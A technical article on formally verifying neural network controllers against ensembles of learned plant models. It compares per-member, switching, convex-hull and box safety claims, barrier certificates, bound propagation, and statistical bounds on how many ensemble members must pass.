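*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities, distinguishes static from dynamic uncertainty. Under static uncertainty, an imagined opponent called nature picks the probabilities once, while under dynamic uncertainty its earlier choices do not restrict its later ones. The switching claim assumes dynamic uncertainty, which may seem too strict because the pendulum obeys the same physics at every step, as it would under one fixed model.

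Some plants change over time. *Polynomial Norms* gives the example of a drone in wind, whose behaviour near a hovering point is roughly linear but varies with the gusts. But an unchanging plant can also behave like a switching one, because different members may be accurate in different states. Suppose member 1 models the pendulum's friction accurately at low speed and member 2 does so at high speed. The real pendulum then follows one member or the other depending on its speed. In the matrix example, an unchanging plant that agrees with member 1 at (1, 1) and with member 2 at (3, 0) reaches (0, 9).

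For a fixed deterministic controller, the switching claim holds exactly when the controller is safe on every unchanging plant that copies some member at each state. If a switching trajectory reaches an unsafe state and visits some state twice, cutting the steps between the two visits leaves a switching trajectory that reaches the same unsafe state sooner. Repeating this gives a trajectory that visits no state twice. A single unchanging plant can produce that trajectory by copying, at each visited state, the member the trajectory used there. The same argument works for the hull and the box.

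*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves a counterpart for systems with random transitions and finitely many states. If the opponent may choose a new model at every step after seeing the current state, the worst case for a fixed policy is no worse than that of one unchanging model built state by state from the allowed set. A small example in the notes shows that a fixed mixture of models is not enough to reach the worst case. One model sends the system to state s₀ from everywhere, the other sends it to s₁, and the reward is 1 for each step on which the state stays the same. Alternating between the models keeps the reward at zero forever, while every fixed mixture gives a positive expected reward.

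The member claim is therefore too narrow for most purposes, even when the engineer is sure that the plant does not change. It would suffice if one member were right everywhere, but training five members from different random seeds gives no reason to expect that. The switching claim is better, but it still requires the plant to match some member exactly at every state. Friction that changes gradually with speed would pass through values between those of the two members, so the switching claim does not cover such a plant. The hull claim covers it as long as the blended friction produces a next state between the members' predictions.

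### The one-step hull and the hull of the trajectories

A common way to display an ensemble's uncertainty is to simulate each member from the same start and shade the area between the trajectories. At each step, this area is the trajectory hull, the set of all weighted averages of the states that the members have reached. A plant can leave the hull even if its every step lies between the members' predictions.

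The matrix example shows that the average plant can leave the trajectory hull. From step two onwards, both members are at (0, 0), so the hull is a single point, but the average plant is at (2.25, 2.25) at step two and moving away. At every step, the plant's next state is exactly halfway between the two members' predictions from its current state. The simulated members, however, each continue from the state they reached by themselves, which already differs from the plant's state after one step.

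In the linear case, the average plant's state at each step is the average of the states that the switching trajectories reach. After two steps, the four possible sequences of members end at (0, 0), (0, 9), (9, 0) and (0, 0), which average to (2.25, 2.25). In general, multiplying out the product of weighted matrices shows that any hull trajectory is a weighted average of switching trajectories. The switching and hull claims are therefore equivalent if the members are linear and the safe states form a convex set. *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions* (Ahmadi and Jungers, 2018) states the corresponding fact for stability and shows by example that it fails for nonlinear members. Neural plant models under neural controllers are nonlinear, so the equivalence can't be assumed for them.

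The difference between the two hulls affects methods that plan several steps ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) use five networks to check each action a learning agent proposes. Each network predicts a tube, a sequence of ellipsoids around its own planned trajectory, and the method accepts an action only if all five tubes satisfy the safety constraints. They assume the real trajectory stays inside the tubes or their convex hull at each step. The constraints define a convex set, so if all the tubes satisfy them, the convex hull does too.

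Accurate one-step predictions do not establish this assumption, because it concerns the trajectory hull. The method reduces the danger by giving the tubes some width, based on each network's predicted variance, and by planning again from the measured state at every step, which leaves errors less time to build up. Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption of an accurate model very strong. In their simulated pendulum task, larger ensembles led to fewer constraint violations on average, which suggests that checking every member is useful in practice but does not show that the real trajectory stayed in the hull.

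### Separate certificates and common certificates

An engineer can prove the member claim by finding a different barrier certificate for each member. In the matrix example, the states (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 0) form a region that member 1 never leaves, and (1, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 0) form one for member 2. Neither region is enough to determine whether a plant that mixes the two members is safe.

The switching claim needs a common certificate, a single function h that satisfies the barrier conditions for all members at once. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(F_i(x)) ≥ 0 must hold for every i. The state then stays in the region where h ≥ 0 whichever member supplies the next step. Conversely, whenever the switching claim holds for all time, a common certificate exists. One choice of h is 1 on the set of all states that switching trajectories can reach and −1 elsewhere, though this function may be far too complicated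 to write down.

Control theory has a close counterpart for stability, the common Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at the target state and decreases along every trajectory, which shows that the system settles at that state. *Lyapunov Differential Equation Hierarchy and Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (2019) notes that a switched linear system is stable exactly when one such function works for all its modes, which correspond to the members of the ensemble. That function can still be hard to find. A computer can check the stability of a single matrix in polynomial time from its eigenvalues, but no algorithm can decide in general whether all trajectories stay bounded when a system switches between two matrices.

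Because Luo and Ma check h at every member's mean prediction, they train a common certificate, which corresponds to the switching claim. The real next state will almost never equal one of those predictions, so a proof of this condition would apply to the real machine only if it extended to the points between them.

### From the members to the hull in continuous time

In continuous time, each member predicts a velocity v_i(x), the rate at which the state changes, rather than a next state. Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019), in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*, use a barrier condition that becomes, for each member,

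∇h(x) · v_i(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes along the trajectory. The function α is increasing and zero at zero, so h may fall while it is positive, but the maximum rate at which it may fall shrinks as h approaches zero. On the edge of the region, where h = 0, h cannot fall.

If this inequality holds for every member, it holds for every weighted average. The rate of change of h under a blended velocity is

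∇h(x) · (λ_1v_1 + … + λ_mv_m) = λ_1 ∇h(x) · v_1 + … + λ_m ∇h(x) · v_m

Each product on the right is at least −α(h(x)), and the weights add up to 1, so their weighted sum is also at least −α(h(x)). The argument requires h to have a continuous gradient, but the certified region can have any shape.

Emam and colleagues developed this for small robots that visitors control remotely and whose wheels sometimes slip. They describe the slip as the hull of a finite set of disturbances, so checking the hull's corners accounts for every disturbance inside it. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of corners. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to disturbances estimated from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions.

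Intuitively, switching and blending are close in continuous time because a plant that follows member 1 for one millisecond and member 2 for the next moves almost as if it had followed the average of the two velocities. *Max-Min Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems and Related Differential Inclusions* (2020) treats stability under arbitrary switching as equivalent to stability when the velocity can be any point of the hull.

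### From the members to the hull in discrete time

Most learned plant models predict the state one time step ahead, and for these models a certificate that is valid for every member no longer automatically extends to the hull. The barrier condition only requires each member's prediction to land in the certified region. If the region is convex, every weighted average of the predictions lands there too, so the certificate is also valid for the hull. If the region has a dent or a hole, the members' predictions can land on either side of it while a weighted average lands in it, outside the certified region.

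Ahmadi and Jungers' nonlinear example illustrates this. Its two members map (a, b) to (ab, 0) and to (0, ab). Both are harmless under any switching. After one step, one coordinate is zero, so after two steps both are. They use the function

V(a, b) = a²b² + a² + b²

which decreases under each member, because both members turn it into a²b². To turn this into a barrier certificate, start the system at (3, 3) and call a state unsafe if either coordinate is above 10. At the start, V is 81 + 18 = 99, and at any unsafe state it is above 100. The function h = 99 − V is therefore a valid common certificate, and it proves the switching claim for all time.

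The average of the two members maps (a, b) to (ab/2, ab/2). Starting from (3, 3), the trajectory goes to (4.5, 4.5) and then to (10.125, 10.125), which is unsafe, so the hull claim fails although the switching claim holds. The trajectory leaves the certified region on the first step, when V rises from 99 to about 451. The members' predictions from (3, 3) are (9, 0) and (0, 9), which both lie in the region, but their midpoint does not. This can happen because the region, where h ≥ 0, is not convex; it has four arms along the axes and curves inward between them.

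This cannot happen if V is convex. Ahmadi and Jungers prove that a convex common Lyapunov function is valid for every model in the hull, because V at a weighted average of the models' next states is at most the weighted average of V at those states, and each of those values is below V(x). For a barrier certificate, only the region where h ≥ 0 has to be convex.

Requiring convexity can make a certificate much harder to find. Ahmadi and Jungers study a pair of matrices multiplied by a factor γ below 1. A polynomial of degree 4 proves stability under switching for every such γ, but it is not convex. As γ approaches 1, the lowest degree of a convex polynomial that can prove stability grows without limit. An engineer who searches only among convex polynomials of a fixed degree can therefore fail to find a certificate for a safe system.

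A certificate with a non-convex region can still cover the hull if it has some margin. Suppose h is smooth, its second derivative is at most L in every direction, and no two members' predictions are more than D apart. A Taylor expansion around the blended prediction shows that h there is at least the weighted average of the members' values minus LD²/4. So h is nonnegative at the blended prediction if it is at least LD²/4, rather than zero, at each member's prediction. If L = 10 and the pendulum models' predictions are at most 0.04 apart, the required margin is 0.004. The margin shrinks with the square of the disagreement, so it is small where the members nearly agree. This scaling also explains the continuous case. As the time step Δ shrinks, the distance between predictions shrinks in proportion to Δ and the required margin in proportion to Δ², so the margin becomes negligible next to the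 change in h over the step.

Luo and Ma's h comes from a neural network that does not constrain the shape of its region, so their condition alone does not prove the hull claim. An engineer who wants to extend the condition to the hull has to show that the region is convex, establish a margin, or check the blended predictions directly. Convexity is a reasonable aim for the pendulum, whose safe set |θ| ≤ 1.5 is convex.

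The box also requires checking its corners, because a convex region that contains the predictions (3, 0) and (0, 3) need not contain the corner (3, 3). If the region contains all the corners, it contains the whole box. A pendulum with two coordinates has four corners, but the drone that Gronauer and colleagues simulate has 12 coordinates and so 4,096 corners. In such a large state space, though, the box has an important advantage over the hull, because it has volume as long as the members disagree at least slightly in every coordinate. The hull of five points has at most four dimensions, so among 12 coordinates it has no volume and would almost always miss the real next state, even if the ensemble were very accurate.

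### An obstacle in the middle

Convexity fails most clearly when the unsafe states lie between two safe routes. Suppose that a vehicle moves forward one metre per step towards a post three metres ahead. Let q be its sideways distance from the line through the post, negative to the left and positive to the right. When the vehicle reaches the post, it is unsafe if |q| is below 0.25. The controller steers away from the line, but the log does not settle whether the wheels pull slightly to the left or to the right:

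Member 1: q′ = 2q − 0.3

Member 2: q′ = 2q + 0.3

From q = 0, member 1 passes through −0.3 and −0.9 and reaches the post at −2.1. Member 2 passes equally far to the right. Switching between them is also safe. After the first step |q| is 0.3. Each later step doubles |q| to at least 0.6 and the pull subtracts at most 0.3, so |q| never falls below 0.3.

A vehicle with perfectly aligned wheels follows q′ = 2q, the average of the two members. It starts on the line, stays on it and hits the post. This may well be the real vehicle, since an ensemble whose members disagree about the direction of a small pull is compatible with no pull. The failure occurs because the post splits the safe set into left and right parts. Complicated dynamics are not the cause, since both members are affine (linear apart from a constant).

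In continuous time, the engineer would at least discover the problem, because no common certificate with a continuous gradient exists for the corresponding vehicle. Any such certificate would also cover the average vehicle, which hits the post. In discrete time, a common certificate exists, and a verifier that tests only the members' predictions would accept it. Its region consists of the starting point and all later positions with |q| ≥ 0.3.

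One remedy is to change the controller so that all members pass on the same side. Adding a constant steering offset of 0.5 to the right turns the members into q′ = 2q + 0.2 and q′ = 2q + 0.8. Let p be the distance travelled in metres, starting from zero. Then h = q − 0.2p is a common certificate. It is zero at the start and negative at the post whenever |q| is below 0.25, and under either member it stays nonnegative once it is nonnegative. The region where h ≥ 0 lies on one side of a straight line and is therefore convex, so the certificate covers every blend of the two members, including the vehicle with perfectly aligned wheels.

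## Verifying the controller against each member

The switching, hull and box claims all imply the member claim, so if a controller fails on even one member, all four claims are false. Checking the members one at a time also takes the least computation, because each run involves only one plant network. This makes it a good first step even for an engineer who wants to prove a stronger claim.

### Unrolling the closed loop

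For a K-step property and an ensemble of M members, the procedure is:

1. Join the controller and one member into a single closed-loop network.
2. Unroll the loop by chaining K copies of this network.
3. Enclose the starting states in a box and propagate bounds through the chain. This gives a box for every step from 1 to K.
4. Compare every one of these boxes with the unsafe states. The last box alone is not enough, because a pendulum that falls at step 12 may have swung back upright by step 50.
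5. Where a box overlaps the unsafe states, split the starting box that led to it and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each piece.
6. Stop when every piece passes, when the verifier finds a start that really leads to an unsafe state, or when time runs out.
7. Do the same for the other members.

Every run has to use the same controller, K and starting states. The engineer cannot choose a different controller for each member, because nobody knows which member the real plant resembles.

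### A bound calculation by hand

Let x be a cart's distance from its mark in metres, negative to the left, and let |x| > 2 be unsafe. The cart starts anywhere between −1 and 1. The controller has two ReLU units, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

This is simply −x, written the way a network would compute it. The first member predicts

x′ = x + 0.5u

so the closed loop halves the distance at every step, and the cart never gets further than 1 from its mark.

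The simplest form of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, handles each operation separately. For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1 and x′ between −1.5 and 1.5. This range for x′ is three times as wide as the true one. The calculation doesn't account for u's dependence on x, so it allows x = 1 together with u = 1, although the controller outputs −1 there. The next step starts from the wider range and multiplies it by 1.5 again.

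Linear bound propagation keeps track of the dependence on x. It is the method behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe and Wu and colleagues used. It encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

Subtracting gives −x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5, and therefore

0.5x − 0.25 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x + 0.25

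Over the starting range, x′ is at most 0.75, half the bound from intervals. Repeating both calculations from the box at each step gives:

| Step | True range | Intervals | Linear bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.56 |
| 3 | ±0.13 | ±3.38 | ±0.42 |
| 4 | ±0.06 | ±5.06 | ±0.32 |

The interval bounds overlap the unsafe states from step 2 onward, so they prove safety only through step 1, although the cart is actually within 0.25 of its mark by then. The linear bounds are also too wide, by a factor of 1.5 after one step and about 5 after four. The proof with linear bounds still succeeds because this controller shrinks the range faster than the error widens it. With a controller that corrects more gently, the bounds can widen until the proof fails.

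Splitting the starting interval at zero removes the error introduced by the linear bounds. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(−x) equals 0, so the upper and lower lines coincide and x′ = 0.5x exactly. The same holds for the other half, with the two units' roles swapped. A real network has many units that switch on at different inputs, so each split fixes the on/off state of only some of them.

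Splitting also takes more computation as the number of coordinates grows. For a drone with 12 coordinates, halving each coordinate once turns one box into 4,096. Wu and colleagues therefore first split the coordinates that appear in the safety constraints, such as position and angle. To choose among these, they compute how sensitive the overlap with the unsafe states is to each coordinate and pick the one with the largest effect.

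### Verified horizons on a single neural plant

In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained controllers for five simulated driving and flying tasks and verified them this way. In each task, a network with two ReLU layers served as the plant model. The table shows the longest horizon over which every starting state passed, next to the best result from five established methods for training safe controllers.

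| Task | State variables | Units per plant layer | Verified steps | Best of the five other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving past moving obstacles | 4 | 10 | 50 | 13 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

These plant networks are tiny, and the horizons are short in real time. The drones' time step is 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. In simulations from ten million sampled starting states, the same controllers stayed safe for all 500 steps of an episode. These simulations are strong evidence about the plant network, but they don't prove safety beyond the verified steps.

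The gap to the other methods reflects how the controllers learned. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for overlap between the verifier's boxes and the unsafe states. If an obstacle extends from a to b and the box from l to r, the penalty is

max(r − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

which is positive only if the two overlap. Training starts with one step and moves on to longer horizons. It keeps returning to starting regions that came close to a violation at earlier steps, because a controller that learns to be safe at step 30 can otherwise lose its proof for step 10. In lane following, the proof came at a cost in performance, with an average reward of 214 compared with 326 to 383 for the other methods. In the other four tasks the rewards were comparable.

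Most of the tasks also needed more than one controller, chosen according to the starting state. A single controller covered 97.6% of the starting regions for the planar drone with fixed obstacles, but only 74.7% for the 3D drone. An engineer can choose controllers the same way with an ensemble, because the choice depends on a state that sensors can measure, not on the ensemble member.

A few difficult regions can shorten the verified horizon for the whole starting set. One of the other methods verified 80 steps of lane following from 99.8% of the starting regions, but only 7 steps from all of them. It is therefore worth reporting both the horizon for the whole set and the share of the set verified for a longer horizon.

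Long chains take a lot of memory and time. To shorten them, Wu and colleagues split the horizon into segments and use the box at the end of one segment as the start of the next. In lane following with a 20-step horizon, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training on one starting region from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds. With a 5-step horizon, it made almost no difference. Each split discards the correlations between coordinates, which can loosen the bounds, but splitting allowed the whole study to run on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card.

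Verifying M members takes roughly M times as long as verifying one, but the runs can proceed in parallel. The larger problem is that this training fits the controller closely to one fixed plant network, which is partly why the bounds stay tight. The same controller may be just as safe on a second member, but its bounds there may be too loose for the verifier to reach a result. The engineer can sum the penalty over all members during training, which takes M times as much computation.

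### What newer tools add

By 2026, α,β-CROWN could handle much more than ReLU networks. Li and colleagues explain that it accepts any function written in ordinary PyTorch code, provided it uses only supported operations, which include products and sines. A member made of the pendulum equations plus a small correction network therefore needs no special treatment. The verifier can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics card. Methods that solve the constraints exactly, using logic solvers or integer programming, avoid loose bounds but typically scale poorly.

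Shen and Chou reduce the growth of the boxes themselves. Their tool, DiffReach, can store a reachable set in the form

c + Az + I

Here z stands for the initial uncertainty and the time, the matrix A describes how each coordinate depends on them, and the box I contains the approximation errors. Because A carries the correlations from one step to the next, the box has to cover only the error left by the linear part. For continuous-time models, the set also covers the times between control steps, which a discrete-time proof does not.

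They applied the tool to systems with up to 72 dimensions and to a real robot pushing a T-shaped object. The number of dimensions does not indicate how long a run a proof can cover. Their planner checks a planned sequence of actions, then plans again from the newly measured state, so its sets do not have to stay tight for a whole run.

Shen and Chou also train plant models with a penalty on large reachable sets. The penalty makes proofs easier, but training ensemble members with it is risky because it favours models that keep nearby states close together, and the real plant may drive those states apart.

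### Certificates instead of unrolling

A barrier certificate h avoids the chain of copies. To check its one-step condition, the verifier divides the state space into boxes and shows that, for each box, either h is negative throughout or h is nonnegative one step later.

Reachable sets can also sometimes guarantee safety for all time. In the cart example, the linear bounds show that every state within ±1 moves to within ±0.75 in one step. The new range lies inside the old one, so the same calculation applies at every later step and the cart stays safe.

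For plants with noise, Mazouz and colleagues tested their probabilistic version on networks with up to five hidden layers or up to 512 units per layer, far larger than those of Wu and colleagues. Each network represented a plant and its controller together. For a pendulum network with one hidden layer, the method proved a safety probability of 99.5%. With five layers, it proved 49%, even after they divided the state space into 1,920 regions. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the method proved 60% with one hidden layer and 3,840 regions, after almost four hours of computation.

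The reported values of β, the amount by which the guarantee may fall per step, fit these probabilities only if the horizon is a single step. Even for the best pendulum result, with β = 0.005, the guarantee would drop to about 50% after 100 steps. Mazouz and colleagues reduced β to 0.000001 in nearly all cases by adding corrective actions where the certificate was weakest. The guarantee then applies to the corrected controller, not the original.

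### Unknown results and counterexamples

α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An unknown result usually means that time ran out before the bounds were tight enough. The engineer should not count it as a pass.

A sensible next step is to simulate the member from many starting states inside the unresolved boxes, beginning with the boxes whose bounds extend furthest into the unsafe states. If a simulation finds a violation, the result becomes "falsified". If none does, finer splits or a longer time limit may complete the proof. If neither does, the engineer has to weaken the claim by choosing a smaller K or a smaller starting set.

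*Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) computes the smaller starting set directly. The method works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the learned model could reach an unsafe state under its controller, allowing for a bounded modelling error. Removing these states from the starting set leaves the safe starts. With an ensemble, the engineer would keep only the starts that are safe for every member.

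A falsified result comes from a specific start, which the engineer can replay on the other members. Suppose another member of the cart ensemble predicts a much stronger motor:

x′ = x + 2.2u

The closed loop is then x′ = −1.2x, so the cart overshoots zero by more at each step. From x = 1 it moves to −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and 2.07. The last of these, at step four, is unsafe. On the first member, the same start leads to 0.5, 0.25 and so on towards zero.

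If every member fails from the same start, the controller is probably at fault. If only one fails, the engineer can feed the states and actions along its path to the other members, one step at a time, and look for the point where the predictions diverge. For the cart, they diverge at the first step, where x = 1 and u = −1. One member predicts 0.5 and the other −1.2, so one recorded transition from the real cart near that state would show which is closer. Counterexamples are therefore a good guide to what data to collect next.

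If the controller fails verification against one member, the engineer should remove that member only if new recordings contradict it. Disagreement with the other members is not enough, because in a region without data the outlier may be the only member that is right.

Alternatively, the engineer can retrain the controller on the counterexample and verify again. Li and colleagues describe this loop as a standard way to obtain a controller that passes, but it changes what the passes mean statistically.

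### What M passes establish

If every member passes, the member claim holds for those M networks, and no statistics are necessary. Statistics become useful when the engineer asks about the networks that other seeds would have produced. Let ε be the share of the seed distribution on which the controller fails. If the members are independent draws from that distribution, all M pass with probability (1 − ε)^M. Setting

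(1 − ε)^M = β

and solving for ε gives an upper bound on the failing share with confidence 1 − β. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the barrier functions.) With five members and β = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. In other words, if 45% of seeds led to a plant model on which the controller failed, about one ensemble in twenty would still show five passes.

| Members that pass | Upper bound on the failing share, at 95% confidence |
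| --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 66% |
| 5 of 5 | 45% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

The first row uses the probability of at most one failure, (1 − ε)^5 + 5ε(1 − ε)^4, instead of (1 − ε)^5. An unknown result counts as a failure, so the bound covers both the networks on which the controller fails and those on which the verifier can't decide.

So the usual five members provide little evidence about the rest of the seed distribution. Training 59 members may be practical when the plant networks are as small as those of Wu and colleagues. For large networks, the engineer may have to accept a weak bound or make no claim about other seeds.

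### The same count in uncertain Markov models

Researchers have developed this kind of argument for Markov models, which have a list of states and a probability for each transition between them. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) considers models whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. It samples the parameters many times, verifies each resulting model, and uses the results to bound the probability that a newly sampled model would satisfy the specification. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) corrects an error in the first version and simplifies the method.

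Their main example is a drone that has to deliver a payload across a valley, with a probability of at least 90% of arriving safely. Each day's weather is one sample, just as each seed gives one plant network here. With 5,000 samples and all types of weather equally likely, they show with 99.99% confidence that the drone can meet this specification on at least 90.6% of days.

The number of samples needed for a given bound does not depend on the number of states or parameters. For an ensemble, 59 passes give the 5% bound whether a member has a hundred weights or a million.

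An engineer often does not know in advance which K is achievable. The first theorem of Badings and colleagues also covers this case, because it allows the threshold in the specification to depend on the results, provided that every sample meets it. Suppose the longest verified horizons of five members are 60, 52, 71, 48 and 66 steps. The engineer can set K = 48 afterwards and still conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 45% of seeds would give a network with a shorter verified horizon. This works because the engineer adjusts a single number. The theorem does not extend to removing whichever starting regions caused problems.

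Their second theorem applies to a threshold fixed in advance and allows some samples to fail. Its bounds are looser than those in the table above because it divides the permitted error probability of 0.05 by the number of samples. For five members, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 60% if all pass and 78% if four pass, compared with 45% and 66% in the table.

In the drone example, the weather is known before the flight, so the drone may follow a different strategy in each sampled model. A controller cannot do this with an ensemble of candidate plants.

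### When the count does not apply

The calculation assumes that the members are independent of each other and of the controller. Members that share layers or are snapshots of a single training run are not independent of each other, and neither are the five most similar networks picked out of twenty. Rejecting every network whose validation error exceeds a preset limit preserves independence, but the bound then applies only to networks that meet the limit.

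Training the controller on the same members is the most likely violation. If the engineer retrains until all five pass, the procedure can only end with five passes, even if the controller fails on most other seeds. The proof for each member remains valid, but the bound on ε does not. This affects any controller trained with a penalty summed over the members or retrained on their counterexamples.

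The remedy is to freeze the controller and then train new members from new seeds. They can be trained on the same log, because the bound concerns the variation between seeds for that log. If a new member fails and the engineer retrains the controller, the next test needs another new set. Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a lucky pass. An engineer who plans up to four attempts can divide the 5% error probability by four, which raises the number of passes needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 86.

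Verifying the controller against each member does not give a probability that the real plant is safe, because the real plant is not drawn from the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces. A thousand passes would reduce the bound on ε to 0.3%, but if every network smooths over the same jump in friction, every proof has the same error. The guarantee can also depend heavily on the chosen distribution. In the drone example, the guaranteed share of days fell from 90.6% to 77% when Badings and colleagues made wind from one direction twice as likely. Even if every member passes, the result does not cover plants that mix the members' behaviour.

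### Drawing new weights at every step

A Bayesian neural network replaces the list of members with a probability distribution over the weights. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti et al., 2021) computes a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that such a model reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state, including for a simulated car with 25 dimensions. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti et al., 2023) adds methods for designing controllers that maximise this bound. The bound is a single probability instead of M separate verdicts, and it holds only for the approximate posterior that training produced. The calculation also draws new weights at every step, whereas an ensemble member keeps its weights throughout. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to a cart that drifts one centimetre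 left per step and one that drifts one centimetre right, with a wall ten centimetres away on each side. Either cart hits a wall at step ten. If the direction is drawn anew at every step, the cart hits a wall within ten steps only if all ten draws agree, which has a probability of 0.2%. A certified safety probability of 99.8% over ten steps would then be correct for the model, even though every fixed plant in the posterior crashes.

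## Verifying against worst-case combinations of members

Verifying the controller against each member separately covers plants that follow one member from start to finish. Proving the switching claim the same way would require a separate verification run for every sequence of members. With M members and K steps, there are M^K sequences, which is about 9.8 million for five members and ten steps, and about 9 × 10³⁴ for five members and 50 steps.

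Practical methods avoid listing every sequence of members. Some carry forward a single set that contains the states reached under all the sequences. Others search for one barrier certificate valid for every member, so the verifier has to check only one step.

### Carrying one set forward

Let X_t be the set of states the loop can be in at step t. The verifier bounds the next states separately under each of the M members, then combines the resulting sets into X_{t+1}. It can keep their union, take the convex hull of that union, or use the smallest box that contains it.

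The vehicle that approaches a post three metres ahead shows what the choice changes. Its sideways distance q follows q′ = 2q − 0.3 under one member and q′ = 2q + 0.3 under the other, and reaching the post with |q| below 0.25 is unsafe. Starting from q = 0:

| Step | Union | Hull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| 2 | ±0.3, ±0.9 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| 3 | ±0.3, ±0.9, ±1.5, ±2.1 | −2.1 to 2.1 |

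All eight values in the union are at least 0.25 in magnitude, so the union proves the switching claim. But the number of pieces doubles at every step, so the union amounts to listing every sequence. It also leaves out the vehicle with perfectly aligned wheels, which hits the post.

The hull stays in one piece and contains every weighted average of the members' predictions from any state in X_t, so it can be used to prove the hull claim. Here the proof correctly fails. In other cases the hull causes false alarms, because it also contains blends of one member's prediction from one state with another member's prediction from a different state. A nonlinear member can also bend a set of states into a crescent, and the hull then fills in the hollow, even if all members agree exactly.

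The hull and the box are the same when there is only one coordinate, but with several, the box also includes combinations of coordinate values that no blend produces. The box is still by far the easiest to compute. Bound propagation already returns a box for each member, so the verifier only has to take the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound in each coordinate. If the merged boxes avoid the unsafe states, the box claim holds, which implies the other four. Five members and 50 steps take 250 one-step calculations.

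The merged boxes are looser than those from separate runs. When a verifier unrolls the loop for a single member, it can track how later states depend on the starting state. Merging discards this dependence at every step, so the overestimates grow faster. Cutting X_t into small boxes reduces the overestimates, because the merged box for a small piece is only slightly wider than the members' disagreement there, but it requires more computation.

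An engineer with two members could keep the dependence by treating the weight as an extra input at each step:

x(t+1) = λ_t F_1(x(t)) + (1 − λ_t) F_2(x(t)), with λ_t anywhere between 0 and 1

This turns the hull claim into a single chain with K additional inputs. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can process this chain because they accept products, although their bounds on the products may be loose.

### CRABS: a barrier for the worst member

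Luo and Ma train their common certificate with CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), an algorithm they published in 2021. In reinforcement learning (RL), a controller improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. CRABS is meant to keep the system safe during and after this training.

They build the first two barrier conditions into the formula for h:

h(x) = 1 − log(1 + e^(g(x) − g(x₀))) − B(x)

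Here g is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state, and B is a penalty for unsafe states. At the start, h is 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, whatever the weights of g. Wherever B is at least 1, h is negative, because the logarithm is always positive. For the pendulum, B is max(0, 100(|θ|/1.5 − 1)). B reaches 1 only at |θ| = 1.515, so h could still be positive in a thin strip of unsafe states just past the limit of 1.5. Starting the penalty slightly earlier would close the gap.

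Training has to meet the third condition, that the loop never leaves the region where h ≥ 0. At each state, CRABS evaluates h at the five members' mean predictions and takes the lowest value. It searches the region for states where this value is negative and adjusts g to raise it. The search moves 10,000 candidate states at random, with a drift towards worse violations. Since each adjustment changes g only slightly, the candidates stay close to the worst states.

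This search can find violations but cannot prove that none remain. An even grid of 10,000 points would have 100 values per coordinate for the pendulum, which has two coordinates, but only ten per coordinate for a system with four. The candidates are more useful than a grid because they concentrate where the condition is closest to failing, but the search can still miss a small violation between them. This is one reason Luo and Ma disclaim formal guarantees.

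CRABS then uses h to collect data. At each step it samples 100 noisy variants of the controller's action and looks for one that every member predicts will keep the next state in the region. If there is none, it uses the controller's own action. The new data improve the members, so they agree more often. The worst member is then less extreme, so the region can grow.

Luo and Ma tested this on four simulated tasks, two with a pendulum and two with a pole on a cart (four state variables). In three of them, high rewards require going close to the safety limit. One task rewards holding the pendulum at about −0.41 radians, the largest angle at which it can stay balanced, so it may not recover from a small overshoot. CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. The other methods had many, with at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the pendulum. A variant of CRABS with a hand-written h also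 had many violations, so using the worst of five members was not enough by itself to prevent them.

CRABS had zero violations, but it started from a controller that was already safe. Luo and Ma trained that controller with ordinary reinforcement learning, picking the first safe version from a run of 100,000 steps. The trajectories also stay near states for which CRABS has data. The result is therefore good evidence that the method explores carefully, but weak evidence that the third condition holds throughout the region.

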